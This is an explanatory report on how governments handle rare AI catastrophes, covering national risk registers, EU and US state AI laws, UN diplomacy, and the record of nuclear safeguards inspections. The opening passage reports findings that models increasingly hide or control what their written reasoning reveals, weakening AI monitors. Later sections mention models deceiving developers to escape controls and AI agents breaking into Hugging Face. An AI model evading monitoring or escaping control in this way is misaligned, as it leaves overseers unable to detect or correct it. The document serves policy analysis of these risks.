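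The second number depends partly on whether people can stop an incident early, which may be getting harder. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when researchers ask them to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

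Weaker monitoring also makes a period without reported incidents less reassuring. If monitors detect only a share *d* of serious incidents and report none in *n* trials, the upper limit on the true rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). For example, 30,000 trials without an alarm would support a rate below 1 in 10,000 if the monitors catch every serious incident, but only a rate below 1 in 1,000 if they catch one in ten.

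## How governments write rare catastrophes into AI law and diplomacy

Governments have written rules for AI catastrophes without an agreed probability. Each set of rules has to address how likely the event is, how bad it would be and who must do what about it. British planners assign numerical likelihoods to other risks but have not done so for AI. American state legislators define severity by deaths and dollars of damage, and describe likelihood with adjectives.

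### The British risk matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 95 risks, and the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score them.

For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". They score its impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural hazards, likelihood is the chance of the event happening within five years. For attacks, the period is two years because malicious threats change faster. The table converts the likelihood bands into annual chances, assuming the danger stays constant.

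| Score | Likelihood in the period | Per year, accidents and hazards | Per year, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

A cyberattack can therefore be about 2.5 times as likely per year as a flood with the same score. Two natural hazards that both score 1, the bottom band, can also differ fortyfold in likelihood, because officials exclude risks below 1 in 100,000 per year and the band extends up to about 1 in 2,500.

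A different weakness of the impact scale is that nothing can score above 5. Suppose one disaster has a 2% chance of killing 10,000 people, another has a 0.1% chance of killing 60 million, and officials rate both as catastrophic. The first gets a higher likelihood score and the same impact score, so a planner who relied on the grid alone would rank it above the second, even though its expected loss is 200 deaths and the second's is 60,000.

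Human extinction from AI could score anywhere from 1 to 4 on the likelihood scale, depending on whose estimate is used. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.02% over five years, and the AI experts' 3% comes to just under 0.2%, so both would score 1. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years comes to more than 5% over five years, which would score 4, the same as a future pandemic.

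### AI as a chronic risk

Officials have avoided this problem by leaving AI out of the grid. The guide distinguishes acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. It classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and the government assesses chronic risks by a separate method.

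The UK government's July 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a four-page entry on AI. The entry concentrates on frontier AI but gives no score for likelihood or impact. It covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and notes that someone might use frontier AI to design biological weapons, but it does not mention loss of control. The Government Office for Science's 2023 paper on frontier AI discussed existential risk at length, but the entry cites it only as evidence that AI can do things like pass exams and generate images.

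In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the science department's AI risk register already included them. He did not promise to add them to the national register, and five months later the new guide still described AI as a chronic risk.

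The label suits some dangers, such as a gradual handover of critical systems to AI that people no longer understand. It fits a sudden loss of control badly, because that would be what the guide calls an acute risk, a discrete event needing an emergency response. Officials have to consider how AI could worsen acute risks such as cyberattacks. They also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, so plans for a long power cut would help whether a storm or an AI system caused it. But such plans would not cover who has the authority to shut down an AI system or how they would do it.

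### What the House of Lords found in 2021

A House of Lords committee examined this system after the first waves of COVID-19, hearing from 85 witnesses and reading the classified assessment. It concluded that the process had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and that the matrix might create false confidence. For many risks, especially attacks, the likelihood was uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

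At the time, officials looked only two years ahead for every risk. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". A group at the Alan Turing Institute, which studies data science and AI, warned that officials were also overlooking how quickly an unlikely risk can become likely. That objection applies especially to AI.

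COVID-19 showed that excluding extreme scenarios can lead governments to underestimate how severe a risk is, as well as to overlook rare risks. In the 2017 register, officials rated the likelihood of emerging infectious diseases at 4 out of 5, but their scenario allowed for only up to 100 deaths in Britain. They had planned for as many as 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and treated a new coronavirus as a much smaller problem.

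The committee also described an alternative from the German risk scholar Ortwin Renn, who sorts risks by how much people know about them as well as by their size. A "sword of Damocles" has a high impact and a low probability, and Renn's examples include nuclear energy. A "Cyclops" has a high impact but a very uncertain probability, and a "Pythia" is uncertain in both. Evidence from forecasters and laboratories suggests that AI catastrophe is more like a Cyclops or a Pythia, though officials usually describe it as a sword of Damocles. This matters because a government can reasonably give a risk low priority if it knows the probability is low, but not if the probability is unknown.

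The government has since answered some of the criticism. It extended the period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, and it now bases impact scores on the most severe consequences, after John Beddington complained to the committee about meaningless averages. It still uses a two-year period for attacks, which would include a terrorist using AI to make a weapon.

### Europe defines risk and lets companies set the limit

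The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. But legislators sorted AI systems into the Act's best-known categories by use, not by probability. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes these categories. Some uses, such as social scoring, pose an "unacceptable risk" and are illegal. Others, such as hiring and border control, are "high risk", and providers must assess the dangers before selling the system. Most of the rest face light rules or none.

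The Act addresses catastrophes in a separate part, on general-purpose models. It defines a "systemic risk" as one that arises from the most advanced capabilities of these models and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify a death toll, sum of money or probability. The Act instead uses a computing threshold, presuming that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

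In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they write "acceptance criteria" that divide the risk into measurable tiers. The tiers must refer to what a model can do, and companies may add estimates of probability. Companies must also leave a safety margin and may release the model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

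This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, but the limit is set by the company that wants to sell the model rather than by a regulator. The Commission can challenge the company's choice. Kent would have wanted people with no stake in the outcome to help set the limit.

### American states count the dead

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

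California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can fine them for breaking their published promises, but it does not tell them how safe a model has to be.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. The bill set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, higher than California's, and banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and largely adopted California's definitions, including its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which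 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

California's thresholds for deaths and damage are roughly consistent with each other. At the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, $1 billion in damage is equivalent to about 70 deaths. But the thresholds are low for harm described as "catastrophic". A bus crash can kill 50 people, and the death threshold in the 2026 Delphi study was 20,000 times higher. The law does not distinguish between an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone, so it does not require developers to take greater care to prevent the second.

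The law sets no numerical threshold for probability. "Foreseeable" is a familiar term in negligence law, where courts ask after an accident whether a sensible person would have seen it coming. Judges can apply it to a car crash because they know a lot about crashes. After a catastrophe without precedent, a company's lawyers could argue that nobody foresaw it, and a prosecutor could point to years of published warnings. "Material" is no more precise. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is a tenth of a death, and it is unclear under the law whether that risk is material.

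These states therefore broadly define severity with numbers and probability with words. As a rough substitute for probability, the statutes apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the assumption that larger models are more dangerous. The definition of an incident also takes likelihood into account in one case. Most of California's categories require that somebody has died or been hurt, so on their own they would cover few near misses. But a developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

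Legislators had good reasons not to set a numerical limit. AI has no methods like those behind the nuclear safety goals, so a limit of one in a million would have encouraged companies to produce calculations that nobody could check. But each company now decides what counts as material, and two companies with identical models could reach different answers without either breaking the law.

### A Chinese-led report ranks the risks

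China's official guidance sorts AI risks by origin. The third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2026, distinguishes between risks within the technology, risks that arise from its use, and risks that follow indirectly. It also adds a section on AI agents.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) explains more fully how to choose between risks. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that China initiated, and the report's contributors came from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei and from British and French institutions. According to a note, the report does not represent any country's position, so it is evidence of what Chinese and foreign experts could agree to publish together, and only indirect evidence of what Beijing thinks.

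The report ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they are already causing harm. An international monitor counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, though the report warns that more news coverage does not necessarily mean more incidents. It describes the likelihood of catastrophic and existential risks as "uncertain", which is more careful than calling it "low".

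The writers plot urgency, rather than likelihood, against potential consequences, and set no numerical thresholds on either axis. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it could spread and how little time people would have to intervene. Where a danger is urgent and its consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, set capability limits in advance and keep the means to shut the system down. For systems that might lead to superintelligence, the writers urge caution in both research and use until developers have established that the systems are safe and controllable.

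This approach improves on the British grid because it still accounts for catastrophes whose probability is unknown. But it assigns dangers with terrible consequences and low urgency to long-term monitoring, and a catastrophe that has never happened can look less urgent than it is. Whether officials classified such a catastrophe correctly would depend on how much weight they gave to the speed of events and how much to the harm already visible.

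The report also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so most governments could not easily check whether their judgements about urgency were right.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

Fry objects to risk-based regulation as a whole. It became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when critics thought excessive rules were burdening industry, and it appealed because regulators could concentrate on the worst dangers and otherwise leave industry alone. This requires them to decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is acceptable. Fry argues that the technical language of risk hides these political choices and tends to favour groups whose interests already count for most. Drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry adds that some AI harms are not calculable risks, because nobody can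 work out their probability or their impact.

The EU banned social scoring as an unacceptable risk because legislators considered it incompatible with European values, not because they had calculated a probability. California's definition of catastrophic risk also reflects a choice, because it counts only harm from a single incident. If an AI system wrongly denied treatment to thousands of patients, one at a time, and 500 of them died, their deaths would not qualify, but an explosion that killed 51 people might.

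This criticism does not mean that governments should stop talking about risk. Lawmakers writing a law based on rights would also have to decide whose rights prevail when they conflict, and opponents can at least challenge a published threshold of 50 people. Fry proposes developing the model further, with more responsive regulators and a wider mix of legal tools. The criticism is strongest where officials present a choice as a measurement. They can do this by calling an AI catastrophe "low probability" when they have no estimate and mainly mean that other problems should come first.

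### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

Diplomats have agreed most easily on how severe the harm from AI could be. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The word "potential" is compatible with any probability above zero, which helps explain why so many governments could accept the wording. The declaration said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety but created no legal duties.

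At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). Catastrophe was one of many topics, alongside child safety, human rights, access for poorer countries and the energy that data centres use. The firmest proposal was Guterres's call for companies to complete child-specific safety tests, under independent oversight, before deploying any system that children could use. He compared this to the rule that a medicine must first be proved safe. His proposal would put the burden of proof on developers without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of harm.

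The mood had changed by September, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Digital Journal reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) that AI was likely to dominate world leaders' meetings the following week. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes what followed. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and on 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained that the speeches lacked practical solutions.

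At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The summit's own call to action instead asked for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

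The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He was drawing on nuclear safety, whereas the candidate who wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons was invoking controls on states. Guterres also asked for common methods to verify risks, which could be part of either approach. Negotiators will have to choose between the two without pressure from Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026.

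### Governments that reject the premise

In July 2026, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Swiss security institute GCSP, listed four risks that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It conceded that loss of control was the most debated of the four. Two months later, the US president openly disputed that risk.

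On 13 September, Donald Trump said that "very negative forces" were warning of things about AI that will not happen, and that the United States must remain the industry leader (Reuters, in CP24's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). Two Anthropic researchers had recently warned of human extinction (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). Trump also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). In a call with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and warned that slowing down could benefit China (Nair, *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*, 2026). At the UN the following week, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

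Trump made two separate arguments. One is that a takeover will not happen, which puts its probability at or near zero and needs much stronger evidence than a claim of "low probability" would. Neither the forecasts nor the incidents of 2026 could support that confidence. The other argument, about China, is the racing problem that Jones described, and it does not depend on the probability being zero. Reassurance about China would answer it better than more evidence of the danger.

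Trump's administration has not dismissed every severe risk. In June 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licences. American officials evidently consider a catastrophic cyberattack plausible enough to test for, even though the president rejects the idea of an AI takeover.

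Other governments question whose problem the danger is more than they question the danger itself. According to GCSP, India and many poorer countries care most about who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. In Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms, and also reported support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Leaders in this position may accept a safety framework if it comes with computing power and expertise, but resist one that mainly preserves the lead of countries that already have both.

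## How nuclear safeguards work and what they have caught and missed

Nuclear safeguards are a precedent for countries accepting controls on AI in return for access to it. For more than half a century, most governments have let international inspectors check their nuclear material, partly in exchange for help with nuclear energy. Inspectors have become good at checking the material that governments declare but have had more trouble finding what governments hide, and they cannot force a government that breaks the rules to stop.

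### The bargain behind inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Under its statute, it must promote peaceful nuclear energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, went much further by requiring all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty recognises those five as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

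In return, these members keep the right to develop nuclear energy, and all members promise to share equipment and knowledge. All members, including the five with nuclear weapons, also promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The five still have their weapons, and many other members complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain.

Inspection is much lighter in countries that have nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states offer the IAEA a list of facilities, and it chooses some to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular items, such as an imported reactor. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports the IAEA's finding that the items under safeguards in these three countries "remained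 in peaceful activities". The finding doesn't cover the facilities where all three made their nuclear weapons.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

A country without nuclear weapons gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the designs of the facilities that hold it. Plant operators then keep accounts of the material that arrives, leaves or gets used up. Inspectors compare these accounts with the government's reports, count containers and fuel assemblies, and measure a sample of them. Between visits, they rely on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container and on cameras that film the places where material could leave.

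The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists ways a state might try to cheat, such as falsifying its records, replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another site for the day of an inspection. Inspectors sometimes visit several sites at once to prevent borrowing. But the standard agreement limits what they can do. They normally give 24 hours' notice before visiting sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they can make some visits unannounced. On routine inspections, they may enter only agreed "strategic points".

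When the figures do not match, inspectors ask the operator and the government for an explanation, since the cause may be a faulty measurement or a clerical mistake. If the answers are inadequate, the IAEA's director general reports to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the statute requires it to report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, can veto a resolution.

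### How much material and how soon

To set how large a loss inspectors should look for, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share from about 0.7% in natural uranium, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

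The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Inspectors have traditionally aimed to detect a loss within about that time.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
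| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 8 kg figure for plutonium allows for losses during manufacture, but the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg, so a skilled state that wasted little could manage with less than 8 kg. A state that removed highly enriched uranium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb parts about three weeks before the next monthly check. However, the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that the state has already built and tested the factories it needs and every other component of the bomb.

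### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose a store holds *N* items and a state has replaced *d* of them with dummies. If inspectors check *n* items, any particular dummy has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample and a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all *d* dummies escape is approximately:

(1 − n/N)ᵈ

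The inspectors choose *b*, the chance of missing the diversion that they are willing to accept. Setting the expression equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If a store holds 200 items, 10 of them dummies, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detection, *b* is 0.1. The tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794, so *n* is 200 × 0.206, or about 41.1, which inspectors round up to 42. Checking about a fifth of the store thus gives them a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy, which is enough to expose the scheme.

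The formula is approximate because it assumes that missing one dummy doesn't change the chance of missing another. Krieger and Burr compare it with the exact probability in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. In this example, the exact method requires checking 41 items, one fewer than the formula does.

The number of dummies depends on how much uranium-235 each item holds. To get 25 kg in highly enriched form, a state has to take ten items if each holds 2.5 kg, but only one if each holds 25 kg. The table gives the number of checks required in a store of 200 items.

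| Items the state must falsify | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 5 | 9 | 26 | 74 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 42 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 22 |

Small items are much easier to protect, because a state has to replace many of them with dummies to get enough material for a bomb. But certainty requires many checks in every case. To be sure of finding at least one of ten dummies among 200 items, inspectors would have to check 191.

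The IAEA therefore sets different targets for different materials. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course for inspectors, gives the usual targets as 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and 50% for less dangerous material. The 50% target falls to 20% when inspectors are only checking seals. In Geist's example, a power station has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. A state would need 15 of them to obtain 75 kg, and inspectors can reach the 50% target by measuring five.

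These figures assume that inspectors recognise every dummy they measure. If they recognise only 80% of them, the chance of detection in the example with 42 checks falls from about 90% to 84%. A state might also remove a little material from many containers, which takes more precise measurements to detect.

Liquids and powders are harder still to account for, because inspectors cannot count them. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year and measures the total with an uncertainty of 1%, or 80 kg. That is ten significant quantities, so a loss of 8 kg would not stand out in the annual accounts. Inspectors at such plants need cameras, more frequent measurements, and sometimes a continuous presence.

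### Why imperfect detection can deter

A government may decide not to cheat even if it has a fair chance of success. Suppose a secret diversion is worth *V* to the government if it succeeds, getting caught costs *C*, and the chance of detection is *p*. On average, cheating pays only if:

(1 − p)V > pC

If *p* is 90%, cheating isn't worth the risk when the penalty is more than a ninth of the gain. The penalty has to exceed the gain if *p* is 50%, and four times the gain if *p* is 20%. A state that leaves dummies in place also faces the same risk at every later inspection. If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding them, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four inspections will, although the state might have finished its bomb by then.

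Inspectors influence the probability of detection, *p*, but the penalty, *C*, depends on what other governments do after a violation is discovered. A government that expects no serious punishment has little reason to fear even a 90% chance of detection, and one that believes it needs a bomb to survive may accept almost any penalty. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more, but calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

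The calculation also covers only the diversion of declared material. A state can instead build a secret plant elsewhere, as Iraq did in the 1980s. If the chance of detection is 90% at declared sites and 10% at a hidden one, a rational cheat will choose the hidden one.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked the fuel at Iraq's declared research reactors and correctly found nothing missing. But after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to accept far more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they did not enter on routine inspections. No sampling formula could have exposed the secret work, because Iraq had left it off the lists that inspectors checked.

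After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel, which was under safeguards, and make a bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. Inspectors had accurately reported that none of this fuel had been diverted, but they could not tell what Iraq would do next.

The IAEA had the right to request a "special inspection" of undeclared sites, but it had little information about where to look. In 1993 it began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the model Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can sign in addition to their existing safeguards agreement. States that do so must report on uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Inspectors can visit more places at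 short notice and take environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces with a cloth and testing it for traces of nuclear material.

Such traces can survive for years. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. Routine inspections had not revealed the building before the attack. *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (Grossi, 2025) reported that samples taken in 2024 at one of three locations in Syria contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Sampling can therefore still help to establish what Syria was doing.

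The Additional Protocol is voluntary. In September 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols, according to Grossi. The IAEA can conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement. Even then, the conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of anything hidden. If, for example, 5% of such states had a secret site and inspectors would find 60% of those sites, a state with a clean result would still have about a 2% chance of having one.

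Inspectors later reached a correct conclusion about Iraq, but some governments ignored it. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators eventually confirmed that Iraq had no active programme.

### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case in which inspectors caught a violation but failed to stop a bomb. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. That year it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

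Inspectors tested this claim by chemically analyzing samples. One isotope of plutonium decays into the element americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. American satellite images also suggested that it was hiding two stores of nuclear waste that could have helped settle the question.

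The IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated an agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium production and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze.

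The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty the following month. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors noticed the discrepancy, and had carried out six tests by the end of 2017. Detection gave other governments years to respond, and they obtained an eight-year freeze at the known plutonium plants, but they had no lasting way to make North Korea comply.

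The IAEA now has to monitor North Korea from outside the country, partly by satellite. In September 2025, Grossi reported that a reactor at Yongbyon appeared to be operating, that there were signs of plutonium separation, and that North Korea was constructing a building that resembled one of its enrichment plants. Satellite images can show steam and new roofs, but not how much plutonium is inside the buildings.

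### South Africa

In South Africa, inspectors had to check that a country had really given up its bombs. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons while outside the NPT, when it had no duty to place all its nuclear material under safeguards. Its government dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence only in March 1993.

Inspectors had to establish whether South Africa had kept any highly enriched uranium. They examined years of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared the amount it could have produced with the amount South Africa declared. They also interviewed people who had worked on the weapons programme and visited the places where South Africa had built and stored the weapons. The IAEA found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

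Safeguards did not cause South Africa to disarm, and verifying that it had done so took unusual cooperation. South Africa opened sites that the agreement did not require it to open, and its leaders wanted the world to believe them. The accounts still had margins of error, as they would for any plant that had run for more than a decade. A less willing government could have concealed records or prevented interviews, and inspectors might have been unable to tell whether the information was missing for innocent reasons.

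### Iran before the attacks

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group disclosed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors then found that the country had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. As in Iraq, the first lead did not come from routine inspections. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions.

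Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accepted closer monitoring. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States nevertheless withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and reduced inspectors' access from 2021.

With less access, inspectors could still check the declared material. By June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which fits Grossi's estimate of material for up to ten bombs. The IAEA based the 440.9 kg figure partly on information from Iran and on how the plants had been running, so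 it is less exact than it looks. Inspectors had tracked the stock's growth but had no power to stop it.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States later joined the attacks. By the end of the month Grossi had withdrawn all the inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president approved a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

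### Inspections in Iran since the attacks

In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to Iran and had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected. They still had no access to the bombed sites. In February 2026, all inspections stopped again because the United States and Israel attacked Iran in a new war. Nuclear facilities were among the places hit, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

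When inspectors returned in early June 2026, they visited only the Bushehr power station. By then the IAEA (2026) had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, including the highly enriched uranium, meaning that inspectors no longer have an unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera footage for it. If they eventually find 400 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg, the other 40.9 kg might be buried under rubble, Iran might have hidden it, or the estimate might have been too high. At 60% enrichment, 40.9 kg of uranium would contain almost exactly one significant quantity.

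On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It did so because Iran had not cooperated with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to three, with eight abstentions. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that the statute had required this step since the June 2025 finding, and that the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran another chance.

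Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry replied by blaming any "non-compliance" on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks help explain why inspectors lost access, but they cannot explain the uranium traces, which inspectors were investigating years earlier, or the Board's finding, which came the day before the attacks began. Still, the United States is poorly placed to press Iran on access, because it sponsored the resolution after bombing the sites it wants inspectors to enter.

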